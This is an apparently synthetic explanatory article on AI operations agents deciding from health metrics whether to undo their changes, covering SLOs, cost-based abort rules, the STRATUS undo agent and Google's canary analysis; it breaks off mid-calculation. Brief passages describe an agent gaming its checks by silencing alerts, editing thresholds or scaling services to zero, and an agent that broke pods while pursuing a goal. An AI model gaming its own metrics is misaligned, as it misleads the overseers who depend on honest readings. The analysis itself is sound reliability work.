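# Using system health metrics to decide when an AI agent should undo its own change

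## How monitoring can tell an agent to undo a change

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and software tools to carry them out. Some agents operate live computer systems by editing configuration, releasing new versions of programs and repairing faults. Any of these changes can make the system worse, so the agent must then decide whether to keep or undo it. It usually decides by reading health metrics, which are measurements of how well a running system is working, such as the share of requests that fail or the time a reply takes.

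The practice of judging changes this way comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), in which software engineers run large online services and write programs to do work that administrators once did by hand. Google's *Introduction* to its book on SRE attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. It recommends using automation to release changes gradually, detect problems quickly and accurately, and roll back safely when problems appear. Detecting problems accurately is the hardest of these steps.

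### Metrics, objectives and alerts

A running system emits telemetry in the form of metrics, logs of individual events, and traces that follow single requests from one component to the next. Engineers choose a few metrics, called service level indicators, to represent the quality of the service. Google's *Service Level Objectives* lists latency (the time a reply takes), error rate and throughput as common choices. A service level objective (SLO) sets a target for an indicator, for example that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the operators accept. Operators repeatedly measure the indicators, compare them with their targets, and decide whether to act, for example by undoing a recent change.

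Some agents monitor and undo their own changes without human involvement. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a network-operations agent that saves a device's configuration before modifying it, then rolls back automatically if its later checks fail or if health metrics degrade past set thresholds. STRATUS, a research agent, undoes its repair if a severity score rises.

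An alert is a notification that fires when a metric meets some condition, and a good condition is hard to choose. If an agent undoes its changes whenever an alert is active, a poor condition can make it undo changes needlessly or leave harmful ones in place. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives examples for a service with a 99.9% objective. If the alert fires whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%, a total outage sets it off within 0.6 seconds, but it could also fire 144 times a day while the service still meets its objective. If the error rate must instead stay high for ten minutes before the alert fires, a service that fails every request for five minutes out of every ten never sets it off, though each of those spikes uses up almost 12% of the month's error budget.

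### What a rollback restores, and what a restart does

A rollback returns the system to the state or software version it had before the change. Restoring an old setting is easy if somebody saved it, but doing so may not undo the consequences of the change. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), a study of agents that modify themselves, found that writing back a saved prompt restored the agent's earlier behavior but could not take back the answers users had already received. When the researchers hid the old prompt and had a model write the undo, the earlier behavior did not return.

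Stored data cause a similar problem. arc42, a reference site on software quality, notes that user traffic can return to the old version at once, but data the new version wrote to a shared database may still break the old one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) says that some side effects cannot be reversed, and recommends identifying the actions that cause them before enabling a change.

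An agent might also try other repairs before rolling back. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look after continuously changing systems, includes two runs with the same kind of fault, a deployment that points to a bad software image. In one run, the agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. In the other, the agent identified the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that a policy check rejected. It rolled the service back two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the rollback to take effect.

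The most common alternative is a restart, and the details depend on the platform. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of machines. Each program runs in a container, which bundles it with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs. One or more containers make up a pod, the unit that Kubernetes assigns to a machine. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes pods as disposable. A pod never moves to another machine; a near-identical new pod replaces it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the replacement is created from a template in the system's stored specification. By default, Kubernetes restarts a container that crashes, waiting 10 seconds before the next attempt, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes.

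A restart or a replacement runs the same version with the same configuration, so it does not roll back a change. Any fault in the version or configuration comes back, although a restart may clear whatever had built up in memory and improve the metrics for a while.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) puts numbers on the difference. Its safety gate assigns each type of repair a reversibility score r between 0 and 1, which the researchers calibrated against 30 recoveries that they had labeled by hand. Configuration rollback scores 0.90 and restart 0.10. The gate then weighs the score against the action's blast radius B, an estimate of how much of the system the action could affect:

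confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions. By default, an action runs automatically if its confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise waits for a human. If a rollback and a restart both had the maximum blast radius, the rollback would run and the restart would wait. Thirty recoveries are little evidence for the exact scores, but the ordering makes sense because restarting a program permanently loses what it held in memory.

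### Monitoring as a test oracle

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior of the system under test. They compare real oracles with an ideal one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in trivial cases. For a rollback decision, the ground truth is whether the change harmed the system, and establishing it requires evidence independent of the reading the agent used.

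Barr and colleagues' two standards for an oracle apply directly to health checks. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so a sound health check would never pass a harmful change. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so a complete health check would never fail a harmless change. Oracles cannot in general be both. They may also return no verdict for some behavior, as when a dashboard shows no errors because no data arrived.

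Health metrics are a weak oracle, meaning that they cover only part of what matters. Some gaps come from where engineers measure. In an example from Google, faulty browser code makes users wait for a web page while response times at the server look fine. Other gaps come from how engineers summarize the data. If one request in twenty becomes far slower, the average may barely change. A service can also return wrong answers quickly, with every request counted as a success. Even simple status labels can be imprecise. For example, a Kubernetes pod in the "Running" phase may have a container that is only starting or restarting.

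In larger systems, monitoring can also miss subtle faults. Huang, Guo and colleagues argue in *Gray Failure*, based on experience with Microsoft's cloud, that these faults tend to cause major breakdowns more than clean crashes do. *Gray failure* (2017), a summary of that work, lists random packet loss, unreliable reads and writes, and severe slowdown among the examples. Applications suffer from these faults, but the system's own failure detectors may not register them. An agent that relies on those detectors would keep a change that caused such a fault.

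### Four outcomes and what they cost

An abort is a decision to stop a change and undo it. Undoing a harmful change is a correct abort, and undoing a harmless one is a false abort. Keeping a harmless change is a correct keep, and keeping a harmful one because the metrics looked healthy is a missed regression. The two errors are rarely equally harmful, because a false abort wastes work and may delay a fix that users needed, while a missed regression leaves them with a broken service.

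Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for such choices: take the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that the change did harm, given the reading. Let C_undo be the cost of undoing a harmless change and C_keep the cost of keeping a harmful one. Undoing then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_undo, and keeping has an expected cost of p × C_keep. Undoing is cheaper when

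p > C_undo / (C_undo + C_keep)

If a missed regression is ten times as bad as a false abort, the agent should undo a change whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, even if the change is probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

Elkan also warns against measuring the costs from different baselines, which is an easy mistake to make with rollbacks. Even when a change is harmful, undoing it takes time and may interrupt service. C_keep should therefore count only the extra cost of keeping the harmful change compared with undoing it. Damage that a rollback cannot repair is the same either way, so it should be left out. This means that a rollback is harder to justify the less it can restore, even when the harm is severe.

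The rule depends on p, which can be surprisingly low even when the check looks good. Suppose 5% of 1,000 changes are harmful, and the check catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Harmful change (50) | Harmless change (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and the agent undoes it | 45 correct aborts | about 48 false aborts |
| Not flagged, and the agent keeps it | 5 missed regressions | about 902 correct keeps |

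A flagged change is harmful about 49% of the time. The agent should undo it if that probability exceeds a threshold, which depends on how bad a false abort is compared with a missed regression. With a threshold of 9%, the agent should undo the change. If a false abort were twice as bad as a missed regression, the threshold would be 67% and the agent should leave the change in place. An unflagged change still has a 0.6% chance of being harmful.

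Only 49% of the flags are correct, mainly because most changes are harmless. Catching every harmful change would raise that share only to 51%, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless changes instead of 5% would raise it to 83%. Axelsson made the same point in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that the false alarm rate limits the performance of intrusion detection software because real intrusions are rare. If only 1% of changes were harmful, about 15% of the original check's flags would be correct.

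### When the agent does the judging

In an ordinary release, one person usually writes the change, someone else has already set the metrics and thresholds, and a program reads the metrics on schedule. An agent may choose the change, the metric, when to read it and how to interpret the result. The figures of 90% and 5% assume a fixed check, which an agent making all these choices does not have.

If an agent took up to three independent readings and kept its change at the first clean one, it would keep 27% of harmful changes, compared with 10% if it took only one reading. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, just to give the service a little longer to settle. An agent that undid its change whenever any of 20 independent metrics looked bad would instead undo too many harmless changes. With a 5% false alarm rate on each metric, it would undo 64% of them.

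Collecting more data does not correct a biased measurement. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* simulated agents that adopt their own updates, ten candidates at a time. With a strongly optimistic evaluator, a naive acceptance rule let harmful updates through in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, and increasing the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 did not change that number. With a mildly optimistic evaluator, the rule let none through. The researchers set the bias, so the result is not an estimate of how often real agents err.

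The cases differ in where the reading failed or could have failed, and five questions bring this out.

1. Was the harm visible in the metrics? If they never registered it, no threshold or waiting time would have helped.

2. Was it visible in time? The observation window, the time between the change and the reading that decides its fate, has to be long enough for the harm to appear. Google's *Canarying Releases* points out that performance defects typically show only under heavy load, so a change that passes at a quiet hour may fail the next morning. A longer window catches more of these and exposes users to the harm for longer.

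3. Was it distinguishable from noise? When the researchers behind *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* ran an unchanged agent twice, the rate of changed outcomes was already 8%. Three real changes gave rates of 24 to 28%, and without the first figure all of that would have looked like their effect. Quiet services are worse: at ten requests an hour, one failure makes an error rate of 10%.

4. Was it traceable to this change? The figure of 70% for outages that come from changes gives neither the chance that a particular change does harm nor the change to blame. Comparing the system before and after is risky, according to Google, because time itself is one of the biggest sources of movement in metrics. Many teams therefore give the change first to a small part of the system, the canary, and compare it with the unchanged rest, the control population, over the same period.

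5. Did the measurement come from something the agent could not alter? William Howden's 1981 description of testing, which DevelopSense quotes, already required an "external mechanism" to check the output. An agent that can silence an alert or edit a threshold can improve the reading without improving the service, which is metric gaming whether or not the agent intends it. The reverse arrangement, a checker with the power to make changes, has its own record. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports that an audit program in a production agent system caused three incidents by applying fixes, after which its operators adopted the rule "audit observes, never mutates."

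## STRATUS: an agent that undoes its repair if a severity score rises

STRATUS, a research system that repairs cloud services, also separates the programs that observe from the programs that make changes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents. A detection agent notices failures, a diagnosis agent looks for their causes, a mitigation agent plans and carries out repairs, and an undo agent reverses repairs that do not work. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read the system. An ordinary program, rather than a language model, decides which agent runs next.

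An earlier experiment illustrates why an undo agent is useful. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 Turbo manage a demonstration web shop. The agents checked whether they had met their goal and tried again if they had not. In one trial, an agent that had to reduce a service's processor use lowered the service's processor time limit, and the service's pods stopped working.

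Chen and colleagues consider the risk of making things worse a main barrier to letting agents act on important live systems. They propose a safety property called Transactional No-Regression, which means that an agent can always undo an unsuccessful repair and that no repair leaves the system with a worse severity score than before.

### The severity score

The score for a system in state s is

µ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

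A is the set of active alerts. V is the set of violations of the service-level agreement, the provider's promise to customers about service quality. L is the set of unhealthy nodes, where a node is a machine that runs the service. The vertical bars mean "the number of", and the positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each alert, violation and unhealthy node counts. If the whole system is down, the score is infinite.

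With all the weights at 1, a system with nine alerts, four violations and two unhealthy nodes has a score of 15. Suppose a repair clears four alerts but makes one more node unhealthy. The score falls to 12, so the repair looks like an improvement. If the weight for unhealthy nodes is 5 instead, the same repair raises the score from 23 to 24 and looks harmful. Chen and colleagues do not give values for the weights, so anyone who adopts the score has to choose them, and that choice can determine whether the agent keeps a repair.

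The score also counts problems without measuring their size. A violation that affects one customer adds as much to the score as one that affects every customer. The number of alerts depends partly on how engineers wrote the alert conditions. A failed database might set off a single alert, or one for each of the twenty services that use it.

### Checkpoint, execute, then keep or undo

The "transactional" part of the name comes from databases, where a transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or all have no effect. In STRATUS, each repair plan is one transaction with three steps.

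1. Checkpoint. The mitigation agent records the state of the system before its first command. Call this state s_pre.
2. Execute. The agent runs its commands in order. Call the resulting state s_post. If any command brings down the whole system, s_post is the crash state.
3. Commit or abort. The agent keeps the repair if the system has not crashed and µ(s_post) ≤ µ(s_pre). Otherwise it aborts, and the undo agent restores s_pre.

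Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with made-up scores for several common repairs, including these three.

| Repair | Commands | Score during the repair | Decision | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty a machine | Stop sending it new work, evict its pods, start copies elsewhere | 12 → 18 → 9 | Keep | 9 |
| Upgrade a service | Reduce it to zero copies, patch it, start three copies | 15 → 22 → 11 | Keep | 11 |
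| Upgrade to a faulty version | The same steps with a bad software image | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undo | 15 |

The agent compares only the first and last scores, so a repair can temporarily make things worse without being undone. This is sensible because many repairs have to take something down before they can fix it. If the agent had aborted at the first increase, it would have abandoned the first two repairs at 18 and 22.

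Chen and colleagues call the intermediate scores "hidden" because the other agents do not see them. Users may well notice the outage, though, because both upgrades reduce the service to zero copies and nothing can answer requests until new copies start.

The rule also keeps a repair that leaves the score unchanged. An agent could make one useless change after another with the score stuck at 15, and the rule would keep them all. The inequality only prevents the score from getting worse, which is weaker than the continual improvement Chen and colleagues describe.

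Unlike Elkan's cost rule, STRATUS's rule ignores both the probability of harm and how serious each error would be. It treats the reading as certain and undoes a repair whether there is one extra alert or a hundred.

### The proof that the score stays below its starting value

The guarantee depends on three assumptions.

- **One writer at a time.** Only one agent can change the system at any moment.
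- **Faithful undo.** When the agent aborts, undoing the repair restores s_pre exactly.
- **Bounded length.** A transaction contains at most K commands. STRATUS sets K to 20.

Let b be the severity score when the detection agent first finds the failure. By the lemma, the score is at most b whenever no transaction is in progress. The proof is by induction. The claim holds at the start, and no step the agents can take makes it false.

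At the start the score equals b, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds at some later moment, so the score is at most b. Three things can happen next.

- An agent reads something. Reading does not change the system, so the score is still at most b.
- The mitigation agent completes a repair and keeps it. It can do so only if µ(s_post) ≤ µ(s_pre). Since µ(s_pre) ≤ b, the new score is at most b too.
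- The mitigation agent aborts a repair. The undo agent restores s_pre exactly, and its score was at most b.

The claim survives every possible step, so it holds after any number of them.

The argument proves the slightly stronger claim that the score measured between transactions never rises. If one repair lowers it from 15 to 11 and the next raises it to 14, the agent undoes the second repair, even though 14 is below the original 15.

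The inequalities do not depend on the limit of 20 commands. The limit ensures that every transaction ends and restricts how much an agent can do before anyone checks the result, but it does not restrict how many minutes the repair takes or how high the score climbs in the meantime. Chen and colleagues chose 20 after running their agents with limits of between 3 and 30 steps. The GPT-4o version of STRATUS solved none of the problems with 3 steps and about 54% with 10, and no agent improved much with more than 15. These tests measured how many steps an agent needs to finish its work, but not how long users can tolerate a half-finished repair.

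### When the score and the harm come apart

The proof assumes that the system stays the same while agents are only reading. This is the step most likely to fail in practice, although it looks the most obvious. It is correct in the formal model, where only an agent's command can change the system's state. Real systems also change when traffic grows, disks fill up, hardware fails or other people release software.

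**A repair can cause damage after the agent has decided to keep it.** Suppose an agent patches a service, the score falls from 15 to 11, and the agent keeps the patch. The new version leaks memory, meaning that it keeps reserving memory without releasing it. Nothing fails for the first few hours. Then the service's machines run out of memory one after another, requests fail, and alerts go off in every service that depends on it. The score rises to 40, far above the supposed limit of 15, even though the agent followed the rule correctly.

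The guarantee also does not cover what happens next, because the detection agent would treat the new trouble as a new failure with a starting score of b = 40. STRATUS could then satisfy the lemma in every incident while the system got worse from one incident to the next. The formal rule also does not specify when to measure severity after the last command, and any fixed wait misses failures that take longer to appear.

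**An unrelated alert can force a false abort.** Suppose a good repair would lower the score from 15 to 11. While the agent is working, a disk fails in a part of the system the repair does not touch and sets off five alerts. The score is now 16, higher than before the repair, so the agent undoes it. The original fault returns and the five alerts remain, which raises the score to 20. Keeping the repair would have left it at 16.

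The agent can also make the opposite error. If a harmful change adds 4 to the score while the end of an unrelated incident removes 6, the score falls by 2, to 13, and the agent keeps the change. Assuming one writer at a time rules out interference among STRATUS's own agents, but disks, customers and engineers can still affect the score and cause either error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that their method cannot handle several agents making changes at once.

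The agent compares severity scores only once for up to 20 commands, so it can keep a harmful command if other commands lower the score by more. For example, if one command lowers the score by 10 and another raises it by 6, the total falls by 4 and the agent keeps both. Checking after each command would let the agent find the harmful one, but it would also make the agent abort repairs like the first two in the table, which have to raise the score before they lower it.

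These are all failures of attribution. The score may describe the system's state correctly, but the agent can't tell from the difference between two scores which events caused the change.

The agent may also be able to lower the score without fixing anything. An alert on a service's error rate can stop firing if the service no longer receives requests, and two of the example repairs include reducing a service to zero copies. STRATUS blocks a list of dangerous commands, but the published list does not include editing alert rules. Chen and colleagues do not report that STRATUS ever lowered its score without fixing the problem, but the formal rule would not detect it if it did.

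### What the undo agent can restore

Faithful undo is the strongest of the three assumptions, and STRATUS does a lot to approximate it. The system runs on Kubernetes, where operators declare the state they want and the software continually adjusts the real system to match. Saving the old declaration and resubmitting it is often enough to undo a change. STRATUS keeps these declarations in a stack, with the latest on top. If an agent deletes a pod and then patches the same service twice, the undo agent reverses the second patch, then the first, and then restores the pod. It follows the stack mechanically and always goes back to the beginning.

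An agent may use a command only if STRATUS has a way to reverse it. STRATUS rejects some destructive commands, such as deleting a namespace (a named group of resources in Kubernetes), and converts others into reversible ones. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

STRATUS also blocks commands that open an interactive session, which an agent could not operate, and commands that chain several operations together, which are hard to check in advance. Where possible, it has Kubernetes simulate a command before running it. Without these precautions, about one in ten of the commands from the GPT-4o version would have left the system hanging.

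However, the saved declarations do not contain everything a repair can affect. Like other rollbacks, the undo does not recover what a deleted pod held in memory or remove what a new version wrote to a database. Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo is not possible for state inside applications or for interactions with the outside world, some of which would need a separate compensating action.

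An email to the wrong person is one such interaction. As Vanlightly points out in *Remediation*, nobody can take it back once the recipient has read it. If an agent's repair restarted a mail queue and sent a thousand customers the same bill twice, the undo agent could restore the queue's configuration, and the score might return to 15 because it does not count duplicate bills.

The undo agent also needs an accurate record of which commands ran. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents' recovery from failures separately from their task performance, found severe duplicate side effects when the confirmation of a command was lost. An agent that receives no confirmation may repeat a command that already worked. STRATUS's stack could have a similar weakness, since the effects of an unrecorded command would remain after the undo.

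*DART* (2026) studies agents that undo a faulty step while keeping the work that came after it, and concludes that saved checkpoints are not enough to make this safe. The agent also needs a rule for deciding which rollbacks are compatible with the work it keeps. Chen and colleagues are exploring a version of STRATUS in which a language model chooses which actions to undo, and that version would need such a rule. Their current version does not, at least for the agent's own commands, because it goes all the way back to the start. However, the undo agent cannot reverse things customers did during the repair that depend on it.

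### The checks that decide in practice

The formal rule is only part of how STRATUS judges a repair. Chen and colleagues also describe three checks that tell it when to stop:

- whether the alert that reported the failure has cleared
- whether user requests succeed, judged by the status codes that the service returns
- whether components such as pods and storage volumes are healthy

The STRATUS paper calls each of these checks a weak oracle on its own. STRATUS combines them into a stronger one and finishes only if all of them pass.

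One test problem shows the benefit of combining these checks. A service was running the wrong program file, but its pods started normally and the component check passed. The request check sent 117 requests in ten seconds, and 115 failed. STRATUS resumed work, found the wrong file and replaced it. In the next check, all 120 requests succeeded.

Requiring every check to pass makes STRATUS less likely to keep a bad repair but more likely to reject a good one. It can still keep a repair that causes problems none of the checks measure, such as slow replies or wrong answers. A short test can also miss infrequent failures. If a new version fails 1% of requests at random, which is ten times what a 99.9% objective allows, there is about a 31% chance that a test of 117 requests will show no failures. The agents are unlikely to notice a slowdown on their own, because STRATUS gives them summaries and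 logs instead of direct access to raw metrics. Chen and colleagues say that models can find raw metrics hard to interpret.

The checks also differ from the formal rule, and the difference affects which repairs STRATUS keeps. Chen and colleagues publish the log of one repair, which does not include the severity score. After the first attempt, the log records a failed validation and a list of problems, including failed requests and crashing containers. STRATUS then undoes everything and tries again, without comparing the list with the state of the system before the attempt.

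In that run, STRATUS therefore decided whether to undo its repair based on whether the system was healthy, whereas the formal rule depends on whether the system is worse than before. A partial repair that lowers the severity score from 15 to 11 passes the formal rule but fails the checks, so STRATUS would undo it. Conversely, a repair might clear the original alert but set off three new ones, while requests succeed and every component looks healthy. The checks would pass because the original alert is the only one they cover, but the formal rule would require undoing the repair because, with equal weights, the score has risen from 1 to 3. The lemma therefore does not automatically apply to a system that relies on the checks.

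The log also shows how much the timing of the checks matters. Someone had redeployed a hotel-booking application without the storage classes it needed, the settings that tell Kubernetes how to provide disk space. The databases could not start, and the services that used them kept crashing. On its second attempt, the agent made the right repair by creating the six missing classes, but when it stopped, three databases were still waiting for storage and several services were crashing.

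Kubernetes was waiting before it restarted them, and that wait can grow to five minutes. STRATUS paused for 300 seconds before its final check, and all 117 requests succeeded. Earlier in the run, it had waited only 15 seconds before testing the agent's work. If it had waited only 15 seconds before the final check, it would probably have judged a correct repair a failure and undone it.

In the same attempt, the agent had also restarted a healthy service because it wrongly suspected a network problem. The final check passed, so the restart stayed along with the real fix. The restart was harmless, but a harmful command could have survived in the same way if the checks had missed its effects.

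### What the undo experiments found

Chen and colleagues measured how much undo contributes by removing parts of STRATUS. They tested three versions on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs small cloud applications and introduces faults into them, such as a wrong network port or revoked database access. All three versions used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
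|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent first undid its failed repair. The published log contains a possible explanation. In its first attempt at the storage problem, the agent created one of the missing storage classes but set it to get disks from Amazon's cloud, which the test system did not use. Kubernetes does not allow changes to that setting once the class exists. If the faulty class had remained, creating the correct one would have produced an error. The undo agent deleted the faulty class, so the second attempt could succeed.

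Thirteen problems is a small sample, and the results vary with the settings. When Chen and colleagues changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, the full version's success rate ranged from 33% to 69%. The gap between retrying with and without undo is 46 percentage points, larger than that 36-point range, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A simpler agent that comes with AIOpsLab solved 6 of the 13 problems with the same model and no undo, twice as many as STRATUS without undo. This suggests that STRATUS depends on undo partly because it makes a series of separate attempts. It retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems and at least five times on more than 30%.

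The experiment tests the undo mechanism much more than the severity score. No version used a different score, weights or threshold, so the results cannot show whether µ is a good way to decide when to undo. Chen and colleagues also do not report how many of the repairs STRATUS undid were harmless or partly successful. To measure these false aborts, they would have needed to use evidence other than the checks to examine the system after each failed attempt.

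They did examine the successful runs, and found that in all nine STRATUS had fixed either the root cause or the condition that triggered the failure. This is good evidence that its checks did not accept false repairs on these problems. But each problem had a deliberately introduced fault in a small test system, so an unrelated alert was unlikely to mislead the agent, and a failure was unlikely to appear after the test ended.

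*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey, recommends giving agents more authority only when tests at that level of authority show both recovery and acceptable side effects. The AIOpsLab success rates measure recovery, but not how failed attempts affected users before STRATUS undid them.

On ITBench, another benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems both with and without undo, compared with 2 when it had only one attempt. Restarting pods was enough to clear the alerts in eight problems, and the agent could easily correct many of its other mistakes on the next attempt. Undo seems to matter most when a failed repair leaves something behind that blocks the next one, as the faulty storage class did.

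Chen and colleagues argue that undo is still valuable on ITBench because an agent's changes may have side effects that do not immediately trigger alerts. This supports undo in general but is a weak argument for their rule. The severity score depends on alerts, violations and unhealthy machines, so it does not reflect those side effects, and STRATUS would reverse them only if the repair failed for some other reason.

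All of these figures are for models from 2024, and newer models may need undo less. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on STRATUS, tested it in *SREGym* on 90 problems with a more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. When there were no unrelated disturbances, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the failures, the highest rate of any agent they tested, which they attribute to its ability to undo and retry. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, repaired 75.6% with the same model. This gap is much smaller than the one Chen and colleagues found when they removed undo from STRATUS, but the two agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of undo.

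## Google's canary service: comparing changed and unchanged machines

STRATUS compares a system with its own past, so anything else that happens during a repair can affect the decision. Google's Canary Analysis Service (CAS) instead compares machines that have received a change with machines that have not, over the same few minutes. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes it as a shared service that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day, including new program versions, configuration edits and new data sets. Ordinary release programs use it, but an agent could call it in the same way.

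### How a release goes through CAS

A rollout tool applies the change to a small part of a service, called the canary. It then sends CAS a request that lists the canary, the control population and the period to compare. CAS fetches the metrics for both groups, runs its checks and returns PASS, FAIL or NONE. The rollout tool then extends the change to more machines, rolls it back or alerts a person.

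Each check uses a statistical function to compare one metric between the canary and the control, and returns a pass or a fail. One check might test whether the canary crashes significantly more often, and another whether it returns more errors. A request can also include more than one pair of groups. For example, if a change to a service's front end might cause trouble in its back end, CAS can compare the back-end processes that serve the canary with those that serve the unchanged front end. If any check on any pair fails, the verdict is FAIL.

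The canary should be measured separately because it receives so little traffic that a fault in it may barely change the metrics for the whole service. In an example from Google, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic. The error rate of the whole service rises by one percentage point, which could pass for ordinary variation, while the canary's own metrics make the fault obvious by showing the full 20% error rate.

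NONE means that CAS could not reach a verdict, for instance because the monitoring data were unavailable. Rollout tools commonly treat this as if they had failed to contact CAS, and a careless default at that point is dangerous. In April 2016, a canary step at Google correctly found that a network configuration was unsafe. According to Google's incident report, reproduced in *Google Cloud Status* (2016), a second bug prevented that result from reaching the program distributing the configuration, so the program treated the configuration as valid and continued distributing it. The Register (2016) reports that the configuration was missing every block of internet addresses belonging to Google's cloud computing service. A program that required an explicit PASS before continuing would probably have stopped.

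### Why the verdict is relative and has no score

CAS tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether the service is healthy. Suppose a failing dependency is already causing 3% of requests to fail on every machine. A new release that also fails 3% of requests has done no harm, but a test of absolute health would block it, even if it contained an urgent fix for another problem.

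A release can pass this comparison even when the whole service is broken, so Google recommends also checking absolute targets, such as service level objectives. Relative tests are also unreliable when the values are near zero. If the control has one error in a million requests and the canary has three, the canary's error rate is three times as high, but hardly anyone would notice. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge this limitation and say it has had little practical effect.

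CAS only observes, while the rollout tool sets up the canary and carries out the decision. This prevents CAS from disturbing the system it measures, although a wrong verdict can still lead the rollout tool to do damage. STRATUS similarly separates its read-only agents from the one that makes repairs.

CAS also does not report confidence scores or p-values, which give the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. Davidovič and Beyer argue that with a score, every rollout tool would need its own logic for deciding when to act. Some of CAS's tests are also rules of thumb, so a score based on them would look more exact than it is. An outage at Google in October 2016 supports their preference for a plain verdict. The canary step gave a warning, but The Register's *Google's crash canaries' muted chirping led to load balancer brownout* (2016) quotes Google's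 finding that it was "not sufficiently precise" to make the engineer on call stop the rollout at once. The faulty configuration reached more sites before further alerts halted it.

However, a plain verdict imposes the same balance between false aborts and missed regressions on every team. By Elkan's cost rule, a team whose rollbacks take seconds and disturb nobody should act on weaker evidence than a team whose rollbacks interrupt service, but a FAIL doesn't show either team how strong the evidence was.

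Meta's Service Health Checker also compares changed machines with unchanged ones, and every code and configuration change has to go through it before reaching Meta's live systems. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes ongoing work to move beyond plain verdicts by reporting how far and how widely a metric went past its threshold, so that rollout tools can respond in proportion. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the size of a breach is a measurement rather than a probability.

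### What a control group removes

Suppose a service normally fails 0.1% of its requests, and a news event doubles its traffic ten minutes after a release. The service is overloaded, and its error rate rises to 0.5%. A before-and-after comparison would make the release look responsible for the fivefold increase. But the surge also raises the control group's error rate to 0.5%, so the difference between the groups is zero. If the canary were failing 0.9% of requests, the release would account for about 0.4 percentage points of the increase and the surge for the rest.

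Daily and weekly traffic patterns cancel out in the same way. KL and colleagues find comparisons more useful than fixed limits for regressions that develop slowly or depend on traffic, because a fixed limit needs careful adjustment to avoid false alarms at busy times. An unrelated disk failure, like the one that could make STRATUS undo a good repair, would also cancel out if it affected both groups equally.

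To use a control group, an agent must be able to apply its change to only part of the system. This is usually possible for a new program version but not for a repair to the only copy of a database. During an outage, a control group also delays the repair for the people it serves.

### What a control group cannot remove

The canary and the control usually share databases, networks and other infrastructure. If a new version locks a shared database, both groups slow down together, and the release may pass because the two groups look alike. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes a related problem at Netflix, in tests of whether limiting video quality would reduce congestion. The limited and unlimited streams used the same network links and queues, so each group affected the other, and tests on a small share of traffic did not accurately predict the effect at full scale.

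Sharing can even make a harmful release look better than the old version. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* (Dauginis and Chen) describes outages at CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, in which a release changed a data format to one the old version could not handle. The canary had fewer errors than the unchanged copies because only the canary could process the new format. CloudKitchens now also tracks its most important operations across all the services involved. Meta's system addresses part of the problem by running the checks of other services closely connected to the changed one.

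A canary may also be unrepresentative. If a fault affects only very large customer accounts and the canary receives no requests from them, comparing the groups won't reveal it. If the canary has only a few machines, one overloaded machine might cause the whole difference between the groups. A larger canary reduces both risks but exposes more people to the change.

Installing a new version usually restarts the program, which may then be slow until it has refilled its caches of recently used data. Comparing it with programs that have been running for days would also make the release appear to cause this slowness. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends starting fresh copies of the old version at the same time as the canary and giving them the same amount and type of traffic. CloudKitchens does this too. CAS instead records how recently the programs started and, when predicting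 which checks will fail, gives more weight to past releases whose programs had been running for a similar time.

Using fresh copies removes the effect of the restart, but an hour-long comparison will not reveal a fault that takes two days to develop. Several other releases may have gone out by the time the fault appears, a problem that Microsoft's Gandalf system addresses.

### Many checks and few requests

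Because any failed check fails the release, CAS's false alarms add up across checks, as they do for an agent that watches many metrics. With 20 independent checks that each have a 1% false alarm rate, the chance that a harmless release fails is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

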